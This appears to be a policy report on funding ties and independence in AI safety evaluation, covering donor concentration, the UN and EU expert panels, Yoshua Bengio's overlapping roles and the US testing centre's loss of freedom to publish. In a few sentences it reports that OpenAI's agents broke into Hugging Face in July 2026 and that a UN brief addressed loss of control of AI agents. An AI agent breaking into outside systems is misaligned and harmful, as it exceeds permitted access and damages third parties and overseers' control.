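The best-known count of AI researchers with technology company funding is now several years old. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) examined the CVs of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could determine whether 83 of them had received funding from any of 14 technology companies. Of those 83, 48 (58%) had received a grant, fellowship or similar support at some point in their careers.

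The share would be 36% of the whole group if none of the 52 people with missing data had taken such money, and 74% if all of them had. The Abdallas also looked at 33 academics who worked on AI ethics. Once they included internships, sabbaticals and joint appointments, they found that 32 had some financial tie to a technology company.

These figures may overstate the problem, because four famous universities attract more company money than most, and a fellowship from 15 years ago counts as much as a current grant. A later study, *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) by Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues, measured authorship instead of funding and found that the presence of industry authors in language processing research grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. Neither study shows what share of AI academics depend on company money in 2026.

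By February 2026 the Alignment Project had over £27 million, about a fifth of it (£5.6 million) from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back the fund. The first round paid for 60 projects in eight countries, which gives their research teams an indirect tie to all four companies.

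That tie is weak for any one team, since OpenAI did not give the grant directly and probably can't take it back. But a government that excluded everyone with any company money would lose all 60 teams, many of which specialize in the faults it wants to find. UK AISI has its own tie, because it tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a fund that both companies support.

### Whether funding changes findings

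The strongest evidence that funding affects research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Each paper compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding.

Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, the first figure implies that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the difference in results and low for the difference in conclusions.

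The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks for bias and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. So an official who checks only whether a study followed good methods could miss the effect of its funding. Sponsors can choose a weak rival treatment for comparison, or leave an unfavourable study unpublished. They may also pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case part of the difference isn't bias.

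An AI developer that tests its own model has similar freedom in how it runs the test and whether it publishes the result. AI also has fewer safeguards than medicine, where researchers usually have to register trials in advance and regulators can ask for the data. The Cochrane findings are therefore a good reason to distrust evaluations that a developer runs or pays for, though they don't justify applying the 27% figure to AI.

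The evidence is much less informative about general gifts to universities. A drug company that sponsors a trial has a stake in its result, whereas a technology company that pays for a student's doctorate may have no stake in the thesis. The gift could still steer the student towards questions the company finds useful, but comparing results would not detect that.

The direction of funding bias is also harder to predict in AI research than in drug research. A drug maker nearly always wants studies to show that its drug is safe and works. An AI developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, to avoid restrictions, or a high one, to impress customers and investors. A foundation that worries about catastrophe may prefer to fund people who find alarming results. Officials should ask what each funder gains from each possible result before deciding which way to correct for bias.

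### Who pays for outside evaluators

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that one foundation, Coefficient Giving, dominates the funding of the organisations that could hold AI companies to account. The article puts the foundation's total grants for AI safety research since 2017 at $336 million, and estimates that this was 30% to 40% of the tracked funding from all sources. The total is not limited to grants to evaluators.

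The $336 million figure predates the article. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* attributes it to an analysis on the forum LessWrong, which put the foundation's total donations at about $2.8 billion and the share for AI safety at about 12%. Since 12% of $2.8 billion is exactly $336 million, the figure may come from multiplying two rounded numbers.

The article later gives $336 million as the foundation's total for all causes since 2011, which can't be right. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts that total at about $7 billion since 2014. The $336 million is therefore a rough estimate of past spending on all AI safety work. The article gives no total for evaluators alone.

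The case of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, is better evidence of dependence. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Coefficient Giving awarded it $36.6 million in November 2025, more than 12 times its 2024 spending. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

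A large grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving gives Redwood some independence from OpenAI, because a firm that relied on OpenAI's fees would risk more by writing a report OpenAI disliked. The grant also makes Redwood heavily dependent on the foundation, which has a tie to another developer, Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The article found no evidence that his job had directly influenced the foundation's grants.

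The article quotes no reply from Coefficient Giving, but it cites a post in which the foundation said AI safety needed more funders. TNW reported that Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, later defended its role in an interview with Semafor. He called paying for safeguards "a really natural role for philanthropy" because governments move more slowly, and added that companies should not regulate themselves. He also rejected the idea that his organisation was "the Anthropic Foundation".

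Berger is right that someone has to pay, and the Hugging Face investigation suggests that philanthropy can have people ready when governments don't. His argument supports foundations funding the field, but it doesn't justify one foundation supplying such a large share of the money.

The source of the money may soon matter more, because more of it could come from fortunes made in AI. Coefficient Giving's wealth comes mostly from Facebook, but Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. One projection puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Paying out 10% a year would provide $37 billion annually, if both companies complete their planned stock market listings.

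*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what happens if a company's employees become the main funders of the organisations that oversee it. An evaluator with 20 donors who have never met could still depend on one company's share price. If the evaluator published a damaging report just before the company's stock market listing, all 20 could lose money. Another weakness, according to TNW, is that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for outside scrutiny even if the risks stayed the same.

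METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million in 2022 from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. METR has since found other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, so it no longer depends on a single donor. It still needs developers to let it test their unreleased models.

### The UN panel's donors

The UN panel's named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues, the researchers at Umeå University who criticised the panel's preliminary report, thought naming the donors was not enough. The panel published no amounts or conditions, and did not separate money from help in kind.

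Readers therefore can't tell how much the panel depends on any donor. For example, it could easily manage without the Omidyar Network Fund if the fund supplied 3% of the budget, but losing 60% might stop the work. The researchers also found it awkward that a panel which warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and companies is funded by three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They wrote that none of this was evidence of capture.

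The critics also have funders. Their laboratory receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both disclosures appeared with the article. If having a donor were enough to discredit the panel, it would also discredit the criticism.

In a September 2026 Byline Times article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) made the more serious charge that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed. The headline names OpenAI and Anthropic and reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts".

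The headline and summary are not enough to establish how serious the problem is. Acknowledging a conflict of interest is different from admitting that a donor changed the panel's findings. Judging the allegation would require knowing which members or budget lines have the tie, the sums involved, the UN's full statement and the decisions the tie could have affected. Without these details, the allegation is a reason to ask the UN for its accounts, but it does not prove that the panel is biased.

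The UN's procedures for answering such a charge are also less settled than those of the IPCC or its counterpart for biodiversity. Member states decide the rules on conflicts of interest in both of those bodies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### One expert with several roles

Yoshua Bengio's posts raise the different question of whether institutions can see how several proper appointments relate to one another. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines his posts as a problem for the institutions and makes no allegation against him. Governments have good reasons to want a Turing Award winner's advice, and the main relationships are public.

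| Role or payment | What it involves | Known safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the International AI Safety Report | Decides the scope and picks the writers | Ministers appoint the chair |
| £720,000 UK contract with Mila, which he founded | Mila employs and pays the report's staff | A conflicts assessment, which is unpublished |
| Advisory board of the Alignment Project | Guides the programme's research focus | The board doesn't choose grants |
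| Grant of up to £697,756 to LawZero, which he founded | Pays for a project that he leads | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| Co-chair of the UN panel | Helps to lead its assessments | Officials assessed members' interests before nomination |
| Member of the EU panel | Votes on alerts and can lead tasks | A public declaration of interests |
| Chair of a group advising the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Advises a body that also backs the Alignment Project | Not described in Kahl's account |

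The British government announced the contract with Mila in April 2025 and awarded it without competition. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) explains that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as chair, and that hiring them through "Yoshua's organisation" would create a direct link to him. The department also cited Mila's expertise in AI safety and its ability to recruit specialists. The contract ran until the end of March 2026, and Mila had already received one worth £200,000 for the report, also without competition, according to Find a Tender.

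This is an unusual justification, because a conflicts assessment should normally examine the tie between the chair and the supplier, and here that tie was also the main reason for the award. The arrangement may well have been practical, since a writer who answers to both a chair and an unrelated employer can receive contradictory instructions. But it left the department with little outside evidence on whether £720,000 was a fair price, and the chair, who was best placed to complain about Mila's work, was also Mila's founder.

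The department marked the conflicts assessment as done. Kahl reports that a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary. A minister replied that the law required the government only to confirm that it had carried out an assessment, and did not say whether a summary would follow. The assessment may be thorough, but because it is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether it covered the price, the supervision of the work or Bengio's other roles.

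In July 2025 Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project. The UK government described the programme as "guided by" this board, while Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* said the board led it. In February 2026 the programme announced a grant to LawZero, a non-profit developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design. Bengio is LawZero's co-president, according to the United Nations.

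In October 2026, the government faced another question in the Lords, about the board's part in funding decisions, the interests its members had declared and the amount LawZero had received. Kahl reports that the government said the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The government gave the size of the grant, which covers staff and overheads for 21 months, but did not address declarations or recusals.

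Separating the board from the choice of grants is a safeguard. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. LawZero went through that process, and nothing in Kahl's account suggests that anyone gave it special treatment.

But a board can affect who wins funding without seeing any applications. If it recommends that a programme favour systems that are safe by design, a team that already works on them has a better chance. The government published the first call for applications on the day it announced the board, so the board could have influenced that call only if officials had consulted its members beforehand. It is still unknown whether they did.

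Like Bengio, the adviser Zico Kolter had an outside stake. Transformer described him as an OpenAI board member, and OpenAI later put £5.6 million into the fund. He might want the programme to study problems that OpenAI would like solved, so the same questions about declarations and recusal apply to him.

### How separate checks can miss a connection

Each British decision had its own procedure. Procurement officials reviewed a contract, grant reviewers assessed proposals, and the officials who chose the advisory board presumably looked for distinguished scientists. Each group could have done its job well without asking about the others' decisions.

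The order of events made this more likely. When the department assessed the Mila contract in April 2025, Bengio was not yet on the Alignment Project's board, and the LawZero grant came ten months later. Even a thorough assessment in April could not have covered these later developments, and nobody had an obvious reason to reopen it when another team made a separate decision.

Suppose a government report describes one approach to AI safety as promising. A research programme then prioritises it, partly because of the report, and gives a grant to a non-profit that specialises in it. The next edition of the report cites the non-profit's results. If one person chairs the report, advises the programme and leads the non-profit, that person's judgement has influenced every stage, yet separate checks on each decision might find nothing wrong. There is no evidence that this happened in Bengio's case.

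Kahl proposes that each institution consider any of an expert's other posts that bear on the task it is giving them, rather than assume that another body has already dealt with the connection. He doesn't want a global supervisor, and he accepts that a British department can't audit appointments by Canada or the UN.

The proposal would take little work. The table above lists seven roles or payments, and each institution needs to compare its own task with only the other six, most of which it can quickly dismiss. For example, the EU panel might decide that the Mila contract is irrelevant to an alert about a chatbot, but that LawZero's work matters when the panel recommends how to make models safer.

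It would also have worked well for the British decisions, because UK AISI was involved in nearly all of them. The institute hosted the secretariat of the Safety Report, needed the contract with Mila and ran the Alignment Project. Its officials could have kept a single page on Bengio's roles and updated it when each new one began, without having to investigate a foreign government.

Such a page could have led to modest precautions. An official outside the project could have checked Mila's price and approved its invoices. Advisers whose organisations planned to apply for a grant could have stayed out of discussions about the programme's priorities. This last precaution would have mattered more in the second round than in the first, because LawZero already had a grant by summer 2026, when ministers announced the second round would open.

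Kahl considers the selection of the UN panel a good example of how to manage interests, because officials assessed declarations before nominating members and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. But officials made these checks before the panel chose its subjects. In September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face attack and the risk of losing control of AI agents. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the brief treated the attack mainly as a failure of the model and gave too little attention to the company's liability.

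The three critics do not mention LawZero in that objection, but the brief's subject is close to LawZero's research. An organisation that develops safer systems has an interest in how governments divide their attention between technical remedies and lawsuits. That does not make the brief wrong, and Bengio probably founded LawZero because he already believed in technical remedies. To handle the overlap, the panel could have a member without such a project lead the work on the passage that compares solutions.

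Kahl's proposal has two limits. First, each institution might correctly judge a connection minor for its own purposes while one person ends up influencing the research priorities of several governments. Second, later appointments may rest on earlier ones. When the British government appointed Bengio to chair the report, it cited his place on a UN advisory board among his credentials. To undo that pattern, a government would have to look for capable people who don't yet hold a prominent post and limit how long anyone chairs the same report, since better declarations wouldn't be enough.

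### Pooled funds, public money, caps and disclosure

Institutions should start by disclosing amounts, because nobody can judge the other remedies without them. A useful disclosure gives the original donor, the sum, the period, any conditions, the share of the recipient's income and an estimated value for any computing credits. For individual experts, Tucker and colleagues contrast the European Medicines Agency, which publishes declarations in a searchable database, with the IPCC, where a committee reviews them confidentially. Confidentiality may protect an expert's family, but there is little reason to keep a £5 million gift to an institution confidential.

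However, disclosure leaves the incentive in place. An evaluator that gets 70% of its income from one donor still needs that donor after publishing the figure.

Capping each donor's share of an organisation's income, for instance at 20%, reduces the dependence directly. OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project would be slightly over that limit, and the programme could fix this by raising about £1 million more from other donors. Redwood would find it far harder, because to accept $36.6 million it would need about $146 million from other donors. Even to cover only its 2024 spending of $2.9 million, it could take no more than $580,000 from Coefficient Giving and would have to raise the rest in a field with few large funders. A strict cap could therefore leave some of the organisations it is meant to protect without enough money to stay open.

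Donors can also get around a cap by sending money through several intermediaries. The cap should apply to the original source of the money, and donors whose wealth depends on the same company should count as one. Otherwise, ten Anthropic employees could each supply 10% of an evaluator's income, and together all of it, without breaching the cap. New organisations could have three years to comply, since most start with one large grant.

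In a pooled fund, many donors pay into one pot and an independent board chooses the recipients, so a company that dislikes one researcher's results can't cut off that researcher alone. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or ring-fenced contributions for the UN panel, so that no government's money supports a particular output. But donors can still threaten to leave the pool, and the threat is serious when there are only four donors. Pooling would help the UN panel much more if donors also committed their money for several years.

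The other weakness of a pool, as the Alignment Project shows, is that somebody has to decide what it pays for. Donors should have no say over the call for applications or the reviewers, and advisers should not help set priorities for a round in which their own organisations will compete. A compulsory levy on large developers would be stronger than voluntary gifts, because a company could not withdraw its contribution after a bad report. But it would need legislation, and a company might claim that the levy entitled it to influence the research.

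Public research money frees researchers from dependence on companies and their shareholders, provided it is in fact public. The US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million programme on AI safety was a formal partnership with Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Such partnerships let a government fund more research on a small budget, but they also give the private partner a role in what looks like government research. A government can avoid this by paying for the core of a programme itself and using donations only for extra projects.

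Public money should fund evaluations of company models, because the government wants a reliable answer and the company has the most to gain from a favourable one. It is less suitable for evaluations of the government's own AI, because the ministry that pays then has a stake in the result. A foundation with no stake in the system could fund a more independent evaluation. If only public money is available, parliament or the national auditor should award it, so that the ministry can't cut the evaluator's budget after an unwelcome report.

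## Protecting experts from the government that appoints them

A ministry whose AI is under review can influence the experts through more than their grants, because it often chooses them, pays them, tells them how the system works and decides whether they stay. An expert may soften a report to keep a post, or lose it for refusing to. The government also has a conflict of interest, because it benefits when people who depend on it approve of its systems and policies. Screening the experts can't remove this conflict, because it is the government's and not theirs.

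Governments need some control over the experts they appoint. Ministers answer to parliament for public money, and someone has to be able to remove an adviser who leaks secrets. Safeguards should therefore limit how officials use their powers over experts without abolishing those powers.

| Lever | How a government can misuse it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | It picks people who already agree with it | An open call, an outside selection committee, and terms that end in different years |
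| Budget | It cuts the money after an unwelcome finding | A separate sum that parliament sets for several years |
| Secretariat | Its officials delay or redraft awkward work | Staff whom the chair hires and manages |
| Agenda | It never asks about the system it is worried about | A right to start work unasked, and money to do it |
| Briefing | It supplies only the favourable records | Direct access to the records and to the staff who run the system |
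| Publication | It holds back a report or edits it | A deadline after which the experts may publish |
| Dismissal | It removes a critic | A fixed term, listed grounds and written reasons that an outside body can review |

A publication deadline needs an exception for real secrets. For example, the ministry could have 30 days to mark passages that would help an attacker, and a parliamentary committee with security clearance could settle disputes. The ministry could then delay a paragraph about an unfixed weakness, but not the finding that the system is unsafe.

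Staggered terms are an easily overlooked safeguard. The European Commission appointed all 60 members of the EU panel for the same 24 months, so it can replace the whole panel in 2028 without dismissing anyone. If a third of the terms ended each year, a Commission displeased with the panel could replace only 20 members each year this way.

### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI, the American testing centre, had few of these protections. Transformer reported in July that no law set out its responsibilities or required anyone in the federal government or at the leading AI companies to listen to it.

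In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. The government hired and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published on 8 November. Accounts of why differ. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute.

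If the Post is right, the government treated a past job as a sign of disloyalty. The usual remedy for such a conflict of interest is a year's recusal from specific matters involving Anthropic. Recusal would have been inconvenient for the director of a centre that tests the company's models, but a deputy could have made those decisions.

The centre then lost control of what it published. In May the White House told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models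 while the government implemented the order. Its staff continued testing models for use inside government.

Lawmakers asked about the reported ban fairly quickly. The Associated Press dates their questions to August, but Senator Budd's office (2026) sent a letter about it on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

It is unclear how completely the centre stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. In July, however, NDTV mentioned published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, without saying when they came out. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) made a narrower complaint on 13 August, asking the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, why the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If the centre was still issuing reports without those findings,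 readers may have been worse off in one respect than if it had issued none, because a report that omits a subject can look complete.

Fall resigned on 20 July, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios in *Scoop* (2026). The administration gave no reason. By then other officials were making the decisions that the centre's tests should have informed. In June the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for nearly three weeks. Transformer found that the centre seemed to have tested the technology days beforehand, but that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. NDTV reported that Gold Eagle, a new federal programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, did not list the centre among its participants.

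In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier, at about the time Burns left, to help manage the centre. The Associated Press then reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. It cited two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff.

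The informality is itself a problem because it leaves the Commerce Department responsible on paper for work that someone else may be directing. With a formal transfer, Congress could look up who is allowed to change a test result and ask that person to testify.

The centre's small budget gives it little bargaining power. It gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much as the centre, because Transformer also counts this year's half of the centre's federal loan. No report shows that the White House cut the budget as a punishment, and the amount has not changed for three years.

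### The argument for closeness

Some people told the Associated Press that moving the centre to the White House could make it more prominent and perhaps better funded. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

The summer's events support part of this argument. The centre was not close to the president when the government blocked Anthropic's models, and hardly anyone used its work. UK AISI is closer to power and appears to have more influence. Its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister for a year, and Transformer reports that the institute works with other agencies and contributes to regulation. Kratsios, one of the two men the American officials would report to, told Congress in July that the centre could use more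 money.

UK AISI kept publishing while its leaders advised ministers, but the American centre had already lost its freedom to publish when it was drawn into the White House. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether anyone altered its findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy in the public interest. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argued that the administration was presenting model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this overshadowed AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

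A bill in Congress would write the centre's present role into law and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST, the standards agency that houses it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, FedScoop reported. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had discussed moving the centre to another department, because the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. A law would make it harder for a president to close the centre, but it would do much less to stop the government from suppressing its reports unless it also required publication and protected the director.

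Even a legal duty to publish doesn't always keep experts' reports public. The Pentagon has an independent office that reviews new weapons, and the law requires it to put its annual reports online. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (August 2026) reported that the office had removed all of them from its public website, including material that had been there for years. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to profile American weaknesses from the reports.

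That worry has some basis, since AI is good at combining scattered facts. It would justify removing some details, but hardly withholding every report. The department had also cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80% after a May 2025 memo. Two members of Congress have demanded an explanation, which they can do partly because the law specifies what the office must publish. There appears to be no similar rule for CAISSI.

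### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt, a professor of psychiatry and pharmacology, chaired the UK's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, whose members are unpaid. The home secretary must consult the council before changing the legal class of a drug, but doesn't have to follow its advice. In January 2009 the government moved cannabis into a stricter class against the council's recommendation.

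Nutt criticised that decision in a lecture at King's College London in July 2009. He also argued that alcohol and tobacco do more harm than several illegal drugs, including LSD, ecstasy and cannabis. The lecture appeared as a pamphlet in October, and within days the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him. Johnson wrote to him, "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy". He later said that Nutt could not both be a government adviser and campaign against government policy.

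Johnson was partly right. The evidence on harm doesn't settle what the law should be, because a minister may also weigh policing, public opinion and the message a change would send. And if the chair of an official body attacks a decision, people may not know whether the chair is speaking for the council. But Nutt's ranking of harms was a scientific claim in the field he was supposed to advise on. Johnson could have answered it, or asked Nutt to make clear that he was speaking for himself.

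Five other members resigned over the next two weeks, and the council's veterinary member left in March 2010. The law then required the council to include a vet and members of certain other professions, and the government wanted the council's advice so that it could ban the stimulant mephedrone. Her departure briefly raised doubts about whether the ban could legally go ahead. Members had some power over ministers because ministers needed a properly constituted council. In 2011 Parliament removed the list of required professions, which gave the home secretary more freedom in choosing members and made resignations less awkward for the government.

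The government's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, published in March 2010, allow independent advisers to publish their research and to discuss their advice in public even when it contradicts government policy, subject to normal confidentiality. Advisers must say in what capacity they are speaking. A minister who intends to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first, and the government should explain decisions that go against the advice. Advisers must respect ministers' right to weigh other considerations.

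These rules would have covered most of the dispute over Nutt's lecture. Their weak point is a clause that neither side should undermine mutual trust, because a minister could still use it against a critic. The government did drop a phrase about working towards a shared position from an earlier draft, after scientists objected that an adviser's job is sometimes to disagree. The principles also lack an independent body to review dismissals.

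The principles protect independent advisers but not civil servants, who have a separate code that requires them to serve the government of the day. This limit matters even more for AI because UK AISI is part of a government department, so the principles do not cover most of its researchers. Ministers could extend the right to publish to the institute's scientists, with an exception for dangerous details and companies' secrets.

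After his dismissal, Nutt founded an independent committee on drugs with private money, and in 2010 he and two colleagues published a ranking of drug harms in *The Lancet* that put alcohol first. A dismissed AI tester would find it much harder to continue working independently. Nutt could work from published research and expert judgement, but a tester who loses a government post usually also loses access to unreleased models.

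### The Environmental Protection Agency's ban on grant-holders

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who led the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred people with current EPA grants from its advisory committees, which review the science behind rules on matters such as air pollution. Researchers had to give up either the grant or the seat. Pruitt said that advisers should be independent of the agency, and that members of three committees had received about $77 million in EPA grants over three years.

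This conflict-of-interest rule applied to only one kind of interest. The ban did not cover scientists who worked for companies that the EPA regulated. It also exempted state, tribal and local governments that received EPA grants, though they depend on the agency's money too. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the share of academics had fallen by more than 20 percentage points on two of the agency's scientific committees. It also found that the agency had skipped the step in its appointment process in which staff document their views on candidates.

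Scientists and environmental groups sued in several courts. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that the agency had given no adequate reason for abandoning its long practice of letting grant-holders serve, and in April she struck down the ban. An appeals court in Boston rejected the government's claim in March that judges could not review such a policy. An appeals court in Washington found in April that the agency had failed to explain the change. In June the agency announced that it would not appeal against the New York ruling.

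The courts held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation before it changes who may advise it. They did not decide whether a government grant creates a conflict of interest, so a better-argued ban might have survived. The case also took two and a half years, and the committees worked with different members for much of that time.

The rulings also did not stop later administrations from changing the membership. In March 2021 President Biden's appointee, Michael Regan, dismissed everyone on the agency's two main scientific committees, saying he wanted to restore their integrity. In January 2025 the second Trump administration again dismissed the members of both committees. Regan may have had better reasons than Pruitt, but fixed terms and listed grounds for dismissal would have restrained all three administrations.

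### When government money creates a conflict

Pruitt's argument should be taken seriously, because a ministry can withhold its next grant from someone who criticises it. The conflict is more serious when the ministry itself awards the money. If a welfare ministry funds a professor's laboratory at its own discretion and then asks the professor to judge its fraud-detection system, the professor should decline the review or give up the grant. If a separate research council chose the project on the advice of other scientists, the ministry has little leverage over the professor, and disclosing the grant is probably enough.

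Barring everyone with public funding from expert panels would do particular damage in AI, where the usual alternative is company money, even though the ban could be presented as a defence of independence. Suppose a panel of 20 has 12 academics with government grants, five AI company employees and three members with neither tie. Excluding the grant holders would leave eight members and raise the companies' share from 25% to 63%.

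Officials can test a proposed conflict-of-interest rule by applying it to the current members and publishing how many would have to leave and what ties the rest would have. They should do this before a dispute starts, and the rule should treat a company grant at least as strictly as a state grant. It also helps if someone other than the minister whose work the experts review decides individual cases.

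### How far the EU panel depends on the Commission

The European Commission has most of the power over its panel. The members recommend a chair and vice-chair by majority vote, but the Commission makes the appointments, and the regulation doesn't require it to follow the recommendation. The panel adopts its own rules of procedure, but its secretariat must propose and agree to them. The secretariat consists of Commission staff, so officials can veto rules on how the panel votes and organises its work.

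The protection against dismissal is better. The European Commission's regulation allows experts to be dismissed only for breaching the rules on independence or confidentiality, so an unwelcome opinion isn't grounds for dismissal. Failing to do the work doesn't seem to be either, because the dismissal rule doesn't mention the article that contains that duty.

However, one of the grounds for dismissal is vague enough to misuse. The AI Office can dismiss a member over a contract with a provider that "could affect" the member's independence. The Office also helps to run the secretariat, which is responsible for identifying conflicts. An official who wanted to remove a critic could look for a minor contract and call it disqualifying, much as the EPA used grants. The regulation provides no hearing or internal appeal, although a dismissed member could probably go to the EU courts. The Commission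 could reduce the risk by asking an ethics officer outside the AI Office to decide these cases and publish the reasons.

Renewal is a less obvious form of pressure. The regulation allows further terms but sets no criteria for them, so a member who wants to stay has a reason to avoid displeasing the Commission towards the end of the first two years. A single term of four or five years would remove that incentive.

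The panel has some freedom beyond its right to prepare alerts. Three members can ask the chair to request a hearing with outsiders, and the secretariat must publish the conclusions. A hearing would let the panel put evidence on record even if the AI Office later closed the alert without explanation.

The panel mostly deals with models that the Commission does not provide, so the Commission has less reason to protect them than a ministry has to protect its own system. But interests such as good relations with Washington and the success of European AI companies could still make a warning about a particular model inconvenient for the Commission.

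### How far the UN panel depends on governments

No single government has that much control over the UN panel. The Secretary-General proposed its 40 members as one list, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The members serve until 11 February 2029 even though the United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, opposed their appointment.

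Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, presumably the panel member who works for Sberbank. Ukraine's representative said this person had close links with Russian state institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and spoke of a potential conflict of interest.

The objection has some merit, because an employee of a state-owned bank depends on a government that has a stake in how the world regulates AI. But Ukraine is at war with Russia and would probably object to most Russian nominees. A test based on state employment would also affect other members, since many professors work at public universities, although universities usually give professors more freedom than state banks give their managers.

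The Assembly had no good way to deal with the objection because it voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could only accept all 40 people, reject all 40 or abstain. The UN said that officials had assessed the nominees' interests beforehand, but it did not publish the results, so other countries couldn't tell whether anyone had considered the bank. A short public statement on each contested nominee, with any agreed recusals, would have answered Ukraine without letting states veto individual scientists.

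A government can't dismiss a panel member by itself, but it can also put pressure on the member at home, where it may control their job, research money or permission to travel. Britain's representative urged the panel to agree on how it would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. A member under pressure could then show that their evidence had gone through the same steps as everyone else's.

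The governments that negotiated the panel also worried about the UN. UN agencies compete for money and responsibility over AI, and an agency that ran the panel's secretariat could steer the panel's work towards its own programmes. Tony Oweke, who took part in the negotiations, writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that states did not want to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on the UN's inter-agency working group on AI.

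The founding resolution, A/RES/79/325, asks the Secretary-General to arrange support from across the UN system, including that working group, and does not name a single host office. The Secretary-General can therefore decide who does the daily work, and that office could still do much of it. The UN could clarify this by publishing which agency employs each member of the secretariat and who writes their performance reviews.

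## Checking that the safeguards work

Requiring experts to declare their interests achieves little if nobody reads the declarations. To check whether anyone does, an outsider needs the right to inspect the expert body's files, or at least a way to put public pressure on the body to disclose them.

### Who can demand answers

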